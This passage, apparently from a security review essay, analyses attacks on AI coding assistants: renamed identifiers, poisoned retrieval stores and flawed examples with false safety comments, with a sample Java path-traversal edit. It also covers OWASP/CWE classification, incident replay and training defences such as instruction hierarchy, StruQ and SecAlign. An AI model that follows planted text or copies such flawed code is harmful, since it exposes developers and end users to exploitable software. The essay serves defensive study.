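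The eight models in the XOXO experiments came out between November 2023 and April 2025. Newer models are more secure on average, but Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 13% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% from Gemini 3.1 Pro worked but were insecure. Those tests involved no attack, so they don't show whether a rename would remove checks that the newer models include.

### A hint or only data

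A model could infer from the name `RAW_QUERIES` that the project prefers raw SQL, or even that search terms should go into the query unprocessed. The name would then be a hint from the attacker, and a strong enough hint is close to an instruction. CWEval avoids this kind of influence by keeping words such as "safe" and "unsafe" out of variable names, so that the names don't hint at security.

But the original name, `USE_RAW_QUERIES`, was at least as suggestive. It contains the same two words plus an imperative verb, which the attacker removed. With both names, Copilot's suggestion checked the setting and then used Django's method for hand-written SQL. If the model had treated the name as an instruction, the original should have done at least as much damage. The rename also changed the label under which the page receives the search term from `q` to `search_query`, which has nothing to do with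 security. This looks more like a reaction to small changes in the input than a response to a hint.

The names in the benchmark attacks support that reading. The search took replacement names from a large collection of real Python code and kept whichever had the desired effect. `adapter_mode` doesn't suggest a careless check of web addresses, and `collection_measures`, the new name in Claude's welcome-message case, doesn't suggest leaving a username unprotected. The renamed functions were connected to the vulnerable ones only by being in the same prompt. Sternfeld and colleagues found that changing a single character in a prompt could have the same kind of effect.

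XOXO is therefore hard to call prompt injection if the term requires an instruction. The attacker supplies accurate data, since the code does what it appears to do, and exploits the model's inconsistent response to it. Some names may still work as hints. Researchers could test this by comparing names that suggest insecurity with arbitrary names, trying each only once.

The benchmark names also weaken the claim that the attack is hard to notice. Štorek and colleagues measured stealth by how closely the edited code resembled the original, and the scores were usually above 98 out of 100. Changing one name will always score well by this measure. A human reviewer, however, would probably ask why a function that builds the web address for a query is now called `collection_measures`. A reviewer wouldn't question the Copilot rename, but the researchers don't report how many of the successful renames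 were as natural.

### The fine-tuning defence

Štorek and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning doesn't stop XOXO. In this defence, a developer attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to its training data paired with the correct answers, and trains it again. Attacks on the retrained models succeeded in 87% to nearly 100% of cases.

Those models were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and a version of CodeT5+ with 110 million parameters. They are far smaller than any of the eight models in the main experiments. In this test they classified C functions as defective or not, rather than writing code. An attack succeeded if a rename changed a correct classification to an incorrect one.

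| Model | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| CodeT5+ | 97.8% | 87.4% |

Retraining helped only CodeT5+, where the attack also needed an average of 444 queries instead of 177. The slight increases for the other two models may be chance. Before any attack, all three models judged only 62% to 63% of the functions correctly, when guessing would be right about half the time, so their verdicts were uncertain and easy to reverse with or without retraining.

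The experiment therefore shows that the defence fails for small, weak defect detectors. Štorek and colleagues suspect the models' size contributed to the failure. They didn't retrain a model that writes code, and they discuss origin tracking and code scanners without measuring how well either would work. It is still unknown whether fine-tuning could teach a large model to keep its security checks when a name changes.

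## Vulnerable examples that the model copies

An attacker can also plant code that contains the weakness and rely on the model to copy it. In the question-search project, for example, the helper file contains an unsafe user lookup. The lookup works, and the file contains no instruction to copy it, but a model that has to write a similar search for questions may use it as a pattern.

Two of the main experiments on this attack concern retrieval-augmented code generation, where the model is given code examples retrieved from a store. Operators often fill these stores from public repositories, so an attacker may only need to publish a vulnerable example and wait for someone to collect it.

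### How an example reaches the model

The system first retrieves examples from a store. An embedding model turns every stored example into a vector of numbers. When a request arrives, the embedding model turns the request into a vector too, and the system picks the examples with the most similar vectors. Some systems instead use BM25, an older method that looks for words the request and the example share.

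Comparing vectors is fast but coarse, because the embedding model never reads the request and the example together. Some systems therefore pass the candidates to a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the request alongside each candidate and scores the match. The system keeps the best few, adds them to the request and sends everything to the language model, which generates the code. In symbols:

R = Retrieve(q, C, K)

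E = Rerank(q, R, k)

y = LLM(q, E)

Here q is the request, C is the store, R is the set of K candidates, E is the set of k examples that remain, and y is the generated code. The attacker has to get the planted example into E and the chosen weakness into y.

Retrieval and re-ranking measure relevance, and a vulnerable function can be just as relevant as its patched version. An attacker who keeps the function's purpose, name and description intact therefore does little to reduce its chance of being selected at either step.

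The eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined search for text instead of comparing embeddings. Such an agent could still find a flawed function, but the retrieval rates in these experiments would not apply to it.

### One vulnerable function in a store of 12,053

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a single planted example affects the security of generated code. They used 12,053 real functions in C, C++, Java and Python. Each had a vulnerable version, a patched version and a description that served as the request. The knowledge base held all the patched versions. For each request, they added the vulnerable function that best matched it, and the system gave the model one retrieved example. The table shows the share of generated code that was vulnerable.

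| Model | Embeddings, clean store | Embeddings, one planted example | BM25, clean store | BM25, one planted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

The planted example raised the vulnerable share of CodeLlama's output by 19 percentage points, from 29% with the clean store to 48%, the study's best-known figure.

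That average hides a stronger effect, because the embedding retriever chose the vulnerable function for only 38% of requests. If the other 62% kept the clean rate of 29%, the rate x among requests that did receive the vulnerable function follows from

0.48 = 0.62 × 0.29 + 0.38x

which gives x ≈ 0.79. By this estimate, CodeLlama wrote vulnerable code about four times in five when it had a vulnerable example to copy.

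The estimate is rough. BM25 chose the vulnerable function for only 5% of requests, and the same calculation for CodeLlama gives an impossible rate of 147%. Something other than the planted example must have caused part of the increase with BM25. Scoring errors may be one cause. A language model decided whether each piece of code was vulnerable, and when two of the researchers checked samples by hand, its accuracy ranged from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python. An error of a few percentage points would matter much less for the 19-point increase with embeddings.

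The experiment also gave the attacker an unusually good match. The store held the patched version of every function the researchers requested, so the clean system could often give the model the finished answer. In a real project, a store would rarely contain the exact function a developer wants. The embedding retriever ranked the right function first for 79% of requests, compared with 14% for BM25. The models evidently copied much of what they received, since the output of three of the four scored at least 0.75 out of 1 for similarity to the reference solution with embeddings, and none scored above 0.25 with BM25.

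The attack is harder when the attacker can't predict the requests. Lin and colleagues tested this in a second scenario, where they grouped the store into clusters of similar functions and planted vulnerable code that resembled the most typical members of each cluster. Planting about 2,400 functions, equivalent to 20% of the store, raised CodeLlama's rate from 29% to 36% with embeddings. Even 9,642 planted functions reached the context slightly less often than one function chosen for the request.

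The results also varied by type of weakness. When the system retrieved vulnerable code, the four models wrote vulnerable code 79% of the time for cross-site request forgery, which lets another website trigger actions in a visitor's name, and 36% of the time for unsafe file uploads.

### Flaws made to order

Lin and colleagues took their vulnerable functions from published security flaws, so their attacker had to make do with whatever flaws existed. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, let the attacker choose both the task and the weakness. The attacker starts with a patched function for a task that developers are likely to request, then removes the protection. One of their examples is a Java function that downloads a log file. Simplified, the change is:

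```java
// Patched: securityCheck rejects names that lead outside the log folder
path = folder + "/" + securityCheck(filename);

// Poisoned: trim only removes spaces at either end
path = folder + "/" + filename.trim();
```

Both versions download the requested log, but the poisoned version also lets a visitor read files in other folders by supplying a file name that leads there. The call to `trim` makes the line look as if it still cleans up the input.

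The researchers made 85 poisoned functions that covered ten types of weakness. They wrote 65 in Java by hand and 20 in C with the help of a language model. They added these functions to a store of 12,053 patched ones, so poisoned code made up 0.7% of the total. The attacker couldn't see or query the victim's system and planted only one function per task.

The system passed all 85 poisoned functions to the model, each as one of three examples for the matching request. An attack counted as successful only if the generated code also contained the chosen weakness. Attacks succeeded in 80% of cases with Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, and in 93% with Code Llama 13B.

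The requests described the poisoned functions' own tasks, which helps explain the perfect retrieval. When the requests were reworded, the system still retrieved all 85 functions, and Code Llama reproduced the weakness in 78 cases instead of 79. Requests the attacker had not anticipated were much safer. Of 50 tasks from another benchmark, eight brought a poisoned function into the context and six ended in vulnerable code.

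### Comments that make a false claim

Gadey and colleagues also added a false safety claim to the comments of each poisoned function. For example, a function with unchecked file paths has the comment "All file paths are validated and normalized". The comment contains no instructions, but it may lead a model to treat the code as safe and copy it. Its security vocabulary may also help the function match requests that mention security.

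A defence therefore can't rely on spotting commands and has to compare the claim with the code beneath it.

The researchers removed the comments to test how much they contributed. The table shows how many of Code Llama's answers contained the chosen weakness. In the first column of results, patched functions replaced the poisoned ones. The last column shows the results with CodeGuarder, a defence that retrieves advice about relevant weaknesses and adds it to the prompt.

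| Weakness | Tasks | Patched examples | Flaw without false comment | Flaw with false comment | Flaw, comment and CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Path traversal | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Operating-system command injection | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| SQL injection | 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Code injection | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
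| Reading or writing outside a buffer | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Buffer overflow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Server-side request forgery | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 85 | 25 | 77 | 79 | 60 |

The flawed code caused almost all the successes. The false comments added two, both in SQL injection, and a difference that small could be chance. The comments might matter more on a system with a defence, where the model also receives security advice, but the researchers didn't test that system without them. A false claim may also have more effect when the model has no flawed example to copy, as the readable starting notes in the INSEC experiments suggest.

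The comparison with patched examples may not isolate the effect of the vulnerabilities. The researchers made the poisoned functions from patched ones and measured how closely Qwen's answers resembled each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.594 to the poisoned functions and 0.169 to the patched ones. If a poisoned function differed from its original by a single call, the two scores would be almost the same. Many of the poisoned functions must therefore differ in other ways too, and part of the increase from 25 to 77 may come from those other changes.

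The scoring adds further uncertainty. GLM-5.1, a large language model, checked each answer against rules for the chosen weakness. When a smaller model scored Qwen's answers under the same rules, the success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Gadey and colleagues preferred GLM-5.1, the stricter judge, but report no comparison with human reviewers.

### CodeGuarder

CodeGuarder comes from the same research group as the experiment by Lin and colleagues. It leaves the poisoned function in the context and adds advice meant to counteract it. In the tests by Gadey and colleagues, 84 of the 85 poisoned functions still reached the model.

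The advice halved the attack success rate for Qwen, from 80% to 40%. The rate fell less for the two models specialised in code, from 80% to 60% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 93% to 71% for Code Llama. Even with CodeGuarder, Code Llama given poisoned examples produced the chosen weakness more than twice as often as it did with patched examples and no defence.

Gadey and colleagues suggest that a model may respond to the advice by adding a superficial check and keeping the vulnerable code. One example in their scoring rules is a function that is supposed to validate web addresses but accepts every address. The defence also raised the average number of tokens per request from 1,238 to 2,236.

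### An import instead of a flaw

ImportSnare, a 2025 attack that Gadey and colleagues describe, uses the same route to make generated code import a package that the attacker controls. The attacker poisons documentation that the system is likely to retrieve. Because the harmful part is in the package, the code around the import can be faultless, and a reviewer would have to check where the package came from.

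ImportSnare makes a malicious package look like the normal choice for the task, whereas the AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found contained an instruction for the agent to install one.

### An experiment that found little copying

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *SoK*, which surveys 149 studies of AI systems for code and adds several experiments. One experiment tested whether models copy weaknesses from an example in the context. It used 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions from a public collection, covering 75 types of weakness. Each model received either the vulnerable or the patched version of a function and then wrote a new function. A language model checked the new function for the weakness in the original.

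| Model | After patched example | After vulnerable example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | +1.0 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.5% | 48.0% | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | +3.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.316 to 0.920. Wu and colleagues conclude that models do not learn vulnerabilities from seeing them in context and call the result encouraging for products that read untrusted code.

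The data don't support so firm a conclusion. A non-significant result means that chance could explain the difference, which is not the same as showing that the difference is zero or negligible. With two groups of 200, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

d ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and d is p₂ − p₁. For Gemini this gives 5.5 ± 9.8, or anything from a decrease of 4.3 points to an increase of 15.3. The intervals for all six models include an increase of ten points. Unlike Munir and colleagues in their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, Wu and colleagues set no margin in advance for treating two rates as practically the same.

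All six differences are also increases. If the examples had no effect and the models were independent, the chance of six increases would be 1 in 64. The models all saw the same 200 functions, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is weak evidence of a small effect.

The paper's text gives different figures, with an average of 47.8 weaknesses per model appearing only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 only after the patched one. Wu and colleagues call this symmetrical, but the difference would amount to an increase of 8.3 points, compared with an average of 3.3 in their table.

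### Why the results differ

Newer models may copy less. Apart from GPT-4o, the models that Wu and colleagues tested are newer than those that Lin and colleagues tested, and several are far larger. But both groups tested GPT-4o, and its rate rose by 16 points in one experiment and by 1 point in the other, so the age of the models can't be the whole explanation. Qwen 3.5 9B, which Gadey and colleagues tested, came out in February 2026, after all the models that Wu and colleagues tested. It still reproduced 80% of the planted weaknesses, though it is a small model.

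The studies differed more in their tasks than in their models. Lin and colleagues often gave the model an example that did exactly what the request described, and Gadey and colleagues built their examples to do so. Wu and colleagues' main prompt instead told the model to study the example's style, then write a different function for a different problem in a different domain, without copying the example's exact logic. A vulnerability in the example, such as a missing check on a file name, has no obvious place in a function that doesn't open files.

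Wu and colleagues also tried three other prompts. One asked for a function with related functionality, and another told the model to use exactly the same patterns as the example, including its handling of errors "or lack thereof". They report consistent outcomes across the prompts but give no separate figures. If the outcomes were consistent, they are better evidence of resistance than the main test, though every prompt still asked for a new function rather than the one in the example.

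The results from Lin and colleagues are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. When the retrieved example closely matched the request, 53% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 28% when the match was poor. But 42% of the close matches were planted examples, compared with 8% of the poor matches, so the increase reflects both more copying and more planted examples to copy.

Some of the gap may also come from what Wu and colleagues counted as vulnerable. When the models read a patched example and then solved an unrelated problem, they supposedly reproduced the original weakness 45% of the time. That is surprisingly often for one particular weakness out of 75, and suggests that the judge flagged a lot of safe code. The judge's prompt named the weakness to look for, and the paper gives no error rate for the judge. In a separate experiment in the paper, the six models were poor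 at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones.

A judge that raises many false alarms makes a real difference look smaller. Suppose it catches 80% of vulnerable functions but also flags 40% of safe ones. If 12.5% of the functions are truly vulnerable, it reports

0.8 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 45%

If the true share doubles to 25%, the judge reports 50%, so the doubling would look like the five-point increase that Wu and colleagues dismissed as insignificant. These invented error rates show how a noisy judge could hide a substantial effect.

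The most likely explanation for the differing results is that models readily copy a weakness when the example solves the task at hand, and do so much less when they have to write something else. A direct test would give the six newer models a vulnerable function and a patched one, request that same function, and check the answers with a security test instead of a language model, but none of these experiments did that. The evidence for heavy copying comes from GPT-4o and from models with at most 16 billion parameters, so it is too early to assume that the leading models of late 2026 behave the same way.

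### Old bugs without an attacker

Models also repeat known mistakes when nobody has planted anything. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs that developers had since fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line, asked them to continue it, and compared the first new line with both the historical bug and its fix.

On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. GPT-4o exactly reproduced the historical bug in 152 cases and the fix in 151. In one example, a program that compares two shapes needs the outline of each, but the original programmer had requested the outline of the first shape twice. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

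The share of buggy lines that were exact copies ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. The average is 44.44% in the paper's abstract, but the figures in its main table average about 37%. The bugs are ordinary ones and may include few security weaknesses.

Guo and colleagues attribute the copies to training data, which probably included both the faulty and the corrected versions of these well-known projects. Alternatively, the surrounding code may make the mistake likely, so that a model and a programmer make it independently. A test on newer bugs, from 2021 to 2023, supports the memorization explanation. GPT-4o still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, but only 21% of its buggy lines were exact copies, down from 83% on the older bugs.

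Unlike in the attacks, the historical bug was never in the context, so removing poisoned examples from a store would not have prevented this kind of copying.

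## Where the cases sit between injection and insecure generation

These attacks could be arranged along a line, with a planted instruction to run a script at one end and a flaw that the model copies from poisoned code at the other. The table compares them on the points that would determine where each one falls. The second column shows whether the attack depends on the model following an instruction that the attacker wrote.

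| Planted content | Must the model obey it? | Where the harm occurs | When | Who could notice | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to run a command, in a rule file (AIShellJack) | Yes | Developer's machine | During the session | Anyone who reads the file or watches the commands | A developer who downloads the file |
| Order to reveal secrets, in GitHub text (Comment and Control) | Yes | Build server and the project's accounts | During the automated job | Maintainers, unless GitHub hides the text | A GitHub account |
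| Setup step with a hidden effect (0DIN) | No, it follows the user's request | Developer's machine | During the session | Anyone who opens the setup script | A developer who tries the repository |
| Git setting (GitSpawn) | No, the model plays no part | Developer's machine | Usually when the agent starts | Anyone who checks the Git configuration | A way to deliver the project other than an ordinary clone |
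| Order to add a backdoor, in a data file (Unit 42) | Yes | Machine that runs the new program | When someone runs the new function | A reader of the data or the program | A post that the victim collects |
| Comment asking for insecure code (Oxford experiment) | Yes | Finished program | When someone exploits the flaw | A reader of the comment, a code reviewer or a scanner | A snippet, library or file that enters the context |
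| Insecure advice in a bug report (FCV) | Yes | Finished program | When someone exploits the flaw | The maintainer, or a reviewer of the patch | The ability to report a bug |
| Meaningless string (HACKODE, ShadowCode) | Unknown | Finished program | When someone runs or exploits the code | A reader who finds the string odd, or a code reviewer | A web page, library or example store, and an open model to search with |
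| Renamed variable (XOXO) | No | Finished program | When someone exploits the flaw | A reviewer who sees that a check is missing | Commit rights and knowledge of a colleague's tool |
| Flawed example (CodePoisonRAG) | No | Finished program | When someone exploits the flaw | A reviewer or scanner, in the example or the new code | Published code that a store's operator collects |

### Two questions on one line

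The line mixes two questions: why the model went wrong, and where the harm falls. The answers vary independently.

In the question-search project, a comment in the helper file can harm the developer's machine by telling the model to run a script, or the website's database by telling it to build queries by joining strings. Both harms come from a planted instruction. If the attacker plants an unsafe user lookup instead, the harm is again to the database, but it comes from planted code rather than an instruction. The 0DIN demonstration covers the remaining combination, in which the harm is immediate and no planted instruction competes with the user's request.

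The comment asking for insecure code belongs fully to both categories, because it injects an instruction and the model responds by writing insecure code. Placing it midway on a single line between them would wrongly suggest that it is half of each. Munir and colleagues describe it as indirect prompt injection "with a code-specific payload". They sort earlier research along two axes, the point where malicious input enters and the kind of harm it produces. The first axis doesn't separate the comment from the unsafe lookup, since both enter through untrusted context. The two differ in whether the model must obey an instruction for the harm to occur.

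A team that treats the case as only an ordinary coding mistake will repair the query but leave the comment in place for the model to read on the next request. If the team treats it as only an injection, it may delete the comment and forget the vulnerable query it has already merged.

### One label or two

Cheng and colleagues count optimised strings, renamed identifiers and decoy code as indirect prompt injection, alongside readable commands. They formally define an attack by its effect, as a set of comments, text strings, names or decoys that makes the model's output malicious, where neutralising the set makes the output safe again.

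The argument for a broad label is that the victim is in the same position in every case. A stranger's text has steered the model, and the developer can't know in advance what form that text will take. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by the security vendor Mend.io, takes this position, treating anything that reaches the context window as untrusted input. The security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* quotes a similar line from OWASP, which places the exposed surface "everywhere a model reads untrusted input".

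Even Cheng and colleagues' label doesn't clearly cover the unsafe lookup, because their decoys are blocks with little connection to the program's main logic, while the lookup is a working part of the project. If the label were widened to include the lookup, it would also cover an old bug that a colleague introduced by mistake, unless the definition also considered intent, which nobody can determine from the code.

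Jha and colleagues take the other side, distinguishing corrupted instructions from corrupted premises. Munir and colleagues classify their own attack as prompt injection, but they give a practical reason for such a division. They argue that a vulnerable snippet copied from a forum is passive because it contains the flaw, which a scanner or reviewer might find. A planted comment is active, and it leads the victim's own assistant to write the vulnerable code, so the attacker doesn't need to hide any from the scanner.

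Each cause therefore needs its own fix. A model that ignored all instructions from untrusted sources would be safe from the comment but could still copy the lookup. Scanning every stored example might catch the lookup and miss the comment. Neither fix deals with a renamed variable, which contains no instruction or flaw.

Separate labels also have a drawback. Jha and colleagues complain that research on prompt injection and on insecure code generation uses different terms, threat assumptions and evaluation methods, which makes it hard to see how weaknesses combine. The broad label is enough for deciding which text to distrust, but two labels are more useful for choosing a repair, provided they name causes, because a single incident can have more than one cause.

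### OWASP's categories

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The current edition, OWASP (2026), appeared in August. It kept the ten categories from 2025 but changed the ranking of eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Prompt injection is still first, and improper output handling has fallen to tenth.

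The ranks are a weak guide to how often each problem occurs. Mend.io reports that practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight and 6,639 recorded incidents carried 25%. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection leads the list despite relatively few recorded incidents.

The planted comment falls under two OWASP entries, prompt injection for the reason the model went wrong and improper output handling for the failure to check what it wrote. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes a scenario in which a software company uses a model to write code and risks SQL injection. That scenario has no attacker, so the entry also fits vulnerable code that a model writes on its own.

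The flawed example is harder to classify. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning as the manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data". Functions that a retrieval system stores as vectors arguably count as embedding data. But SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains that the 2026 list also has an entry for vector and embedding weaknesses, which includes poisoned retrieval results. A vulnerable function stored this way therefore fits two entries. If the same function is in an ordinary project file and an agent finds it by text search, neither entry describes it well, though OWASP's very broad definition of prompt injection might.

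OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025. Mend.io interprets the general list as applying to a model used as a component of an application, and the agent list as applying instead once the model can call tools. The same planted comment can therefore fall under different lists depending on which coding tool reads it.

### CWE-1427 and CWE-1426

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list maintained by the non-profit MITRE, classifies weaknesses in products rather than attacks. The case of the poisoned helper file involves two products, the coding tool and the website. The website's weakness is SQL injection (CWE-89), whoever wrote the query, but it is less obvious which number applies to the coding tool.

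MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. MITRE gives "prompt injection" as an alternative term. In a note to analysts, however, MITRE warns that a different number may be needed if the real problem is a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Poisoned source code is often such a source, but MITRE doesn't specify in the note which number to use instead. The note remains in version 5.0, released in October 2026, as CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows.

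MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that don't sufficiently check a generative model's output. It seems to fit an assistant that passes on a vulnerable query, but MITRE discourages analysts from assigning it to real vulnerabilities, partly because they often misinterpret it. In the entry, MITRE calls prompt injection "an attack that works against many different weaknesses" and directs analysts to CWE-77 (command injection) for most such cases, and to CWE-94 (code injection) for cases where a product directly executes the model's output.

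Vendors apply these numbers unevenly. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 vulnerability records under CWE-1427. In one, Amazon describes a flaw in its Kiro Web development environment that let an attacker run commands by having the agent repeat crafted content. Amazon gave it both CWE-1427 and the number for operating-system command injection. In another, IBM describes an unsafe library call in the IBM i operating system and mentions no language model, so CWE-1427 is probably a mistake there. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three records under CWE-1426, including one for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

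Neither number fits an attack that works by renaming a variable. The closest match in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* is probably CWE-1039, which covers systems that fail to handle inputs altered so that the system misidentifies them. But that entry concerns recognition, for example of images or audio, whereas XOXO changes the code a model writes.

In the same overview, from April 2026, MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to tell from the underlying weaknesses. It also suggests that the distinction between control and data may matter less than AI researchers think, because CWE mostly classifies insecure behaviour, whatever produced it. On that view, the comment, the rename and the lookup look alike. Version 5.0 at least lets MITRE record such cases. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), entries can now have an "Overlaps" relationship, with a note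 of the dimensions on which they differ.

### Finding the cause after an incident

Suppose a security test finds that the website's search function, which a coding tool wrote, is open to SQL injection. The helper file contains three possible causes: a comment that recommends building queries by joining strings, a setting that a contributor recently renamed, and the unsafe user lookup. The team can look for the cause by rerunning the task.

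It first needs the original context, the same model version and settings, and a test for this particular flaw. The context may be the hardest to get, since none of the seven assistants in the XOXO survey let developers log it. The team then runs the same request many times under each of these conditions:

1. the context as found;
2. the comment removed;
3. the comment removed and the names neutralised;
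4. the comment removed, the names neutralised and the lookup patched;
5. a clean baseline, built from the last version of the files that the team trusts.

Cheng and colleagues automate a related replacement test in their defence, CodeSentinel. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Replay | Vulnerable answers in 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|
| Context as found | 87 |
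| Comment removed | 60 |
| Comment removed, names neutralised | 59 |
| Comment removed, names neutralised, lookup patched | 10 |
| Clean baseline | 9 |
| Extra replay: only the lookup patched | 70 |

The fourth result is close to the baseline, so the three suspected causes together explain almost all of the problem. If it had stayed well above the baseline, the team would have to search other files and the text strings in the code, where ShadowCode's string still worked. A high baseline would mean that the model tends to write this flaw on its own.

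How much each cause appears to matter depends on which one the team removes first. In the original order, removing the comment lowers the count by 27, and patching the lookup later lowers it by 49. In the extra replay, patching the lookup first lowers the count by only 17, from 87 to 70, which leaves a drop of about 60 for removing the comment. The cause removed first appears smaller because the other can still produce the flaw. If the team stopped after deleting the comment, the tool would improve but still write vulnerable code 60% of the time.

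A short calculation tests whether the two causes act independently. With neither present, 90% of answers are safe. With only the comment, 30% are safe, and with only the lookup, 40%. If each cause spoils a fixed share of the answers that would otherwise be safe, the vulnerable share with both present should be

1 − 0.90 × (0.30 / 0.90) × (0.40 / 0.90) ≈ 87%

which matches the invented result. (The calculation ignores the renamed setting, which made almost no difference.)

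A much higher observed rate would suggest that the causes reinforce each other. A false safety claim might do nothing without flawed code to support, while the model might reject the flawed code without the claim. If, again with invented numbers, each alone gives 12% and the two together give 60%, removing either one cuts the rate to 12%, and whichever the team removes first will look like the only cause. To detect both patterns, the team has to test each suspected cause alone and in combination, which takes eight conditions for three causes.

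A single replay of each condition would be almost useless because, with these numbers, the poisoned context gives safe code about one time in eight and the clean one gives vulnerable code about one time in eleven. MITRE recommends repeating each test for this reason, and testing again whenever the model changes. With 100 runs per condition, the 27-point effect of removing the comment has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. With ten runs, a fall from nine vulnerable answers to six would have a margin of about 36 points, which is larger than the 30-point fall. Even 100 runs can't completely rule out an effect from the renamed setting, since its one-point difference has a margin of about 14 points.

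Repetition helps less if the tool runs at a temperature near zero, as several assistants do, because every run gives nearly the same answer. The team can instead vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request or the other files in the context, and count results across the variations.

The edits can also give misleading results. XOXO succeeded by finding arbitrary new names that changed the model's answer, so even a "neutral" name could change whether the model's code includes a security check. The team should try several sets of names, and test both deleting the comment and replacing it with a harmless one of similar length.

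If an agent ran a command during the incident, the team can run the same replays in an isolated machine and count commands instead of flaws. It should also start the tool with the model disconnected. If the command still runs, as it could with GitSpawn, text in the context did not cause it.

The replays show which text changed the output, but not whether an attacker or a careless colleague wrote it, because the rates would be the same either way. To find out, the team has to check the project's history for who added the text and when.

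## Defences that separate instructions from data and limit the agent

Developers can prevent harm by making the model less likely to follow planted text, or by restricting what the model can do if it follows that text. Tracing the cause of a vulnerable function helps only after the tool has written the function.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Role tags label where text came from, but a model has to learn how much authority each tag carries. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, April 2024) describes a method for teaching this. It ranks the operator's system message highest, the user's messages next and tool output lowest. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the goals of the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

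For compatible instructions, the team split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo became 63% better at protecting its system message. Its resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to bypass a model's safety rules, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests.

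Wallace and colleagues assumed that every instruction in web pages and tool output conflicts with the user's wishes. That suits an assistant that summarises websites, but a coding agent also reads setup notes and coding rules through its tools, and developers want it to follow most of them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, but extra levels don't help when an attacker has added one line to a genuine rule file.

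The ranking also depends on the tool labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the software around the model rebuilds untrusted content at a higher instruction level, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a role tag or confuse the model. The coding assistant in Unit 42's research had a similar weakness, because it presented an attached file as a message from the user.

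*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, February 2024) borrows the idea of the parameterised query. An application passes its prompt and its data separately, and a front end joins them with reserved separators and filters out any text in the data that could imitate those separators. Chen, Piet and colleagues trained the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, training it to answer the genuine prompt in both cases.

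With StruQ, every hand-written attack on Llama and Mistral models succeeded less than 2% of the time, but automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate from 97% to 9% for an attack refined by another language model, but only from 97% to 58% for a gradient search like ShadowCode's. The model still reads prompt and data as one sequence, unlike a database with a parameterised query, and only its training discourages it from following instructions in the data.

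SecAlign, published in October 2024, also trains the model on the answer it should avoid. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, built sets of three texts: an input x that contains an injection, a good answer y₊ that responds to the genuine instruction, and a bad answer y₋ that responds to the injected one. A standard method for such data, direct preference optimization, minimises

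L = −log σ(β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

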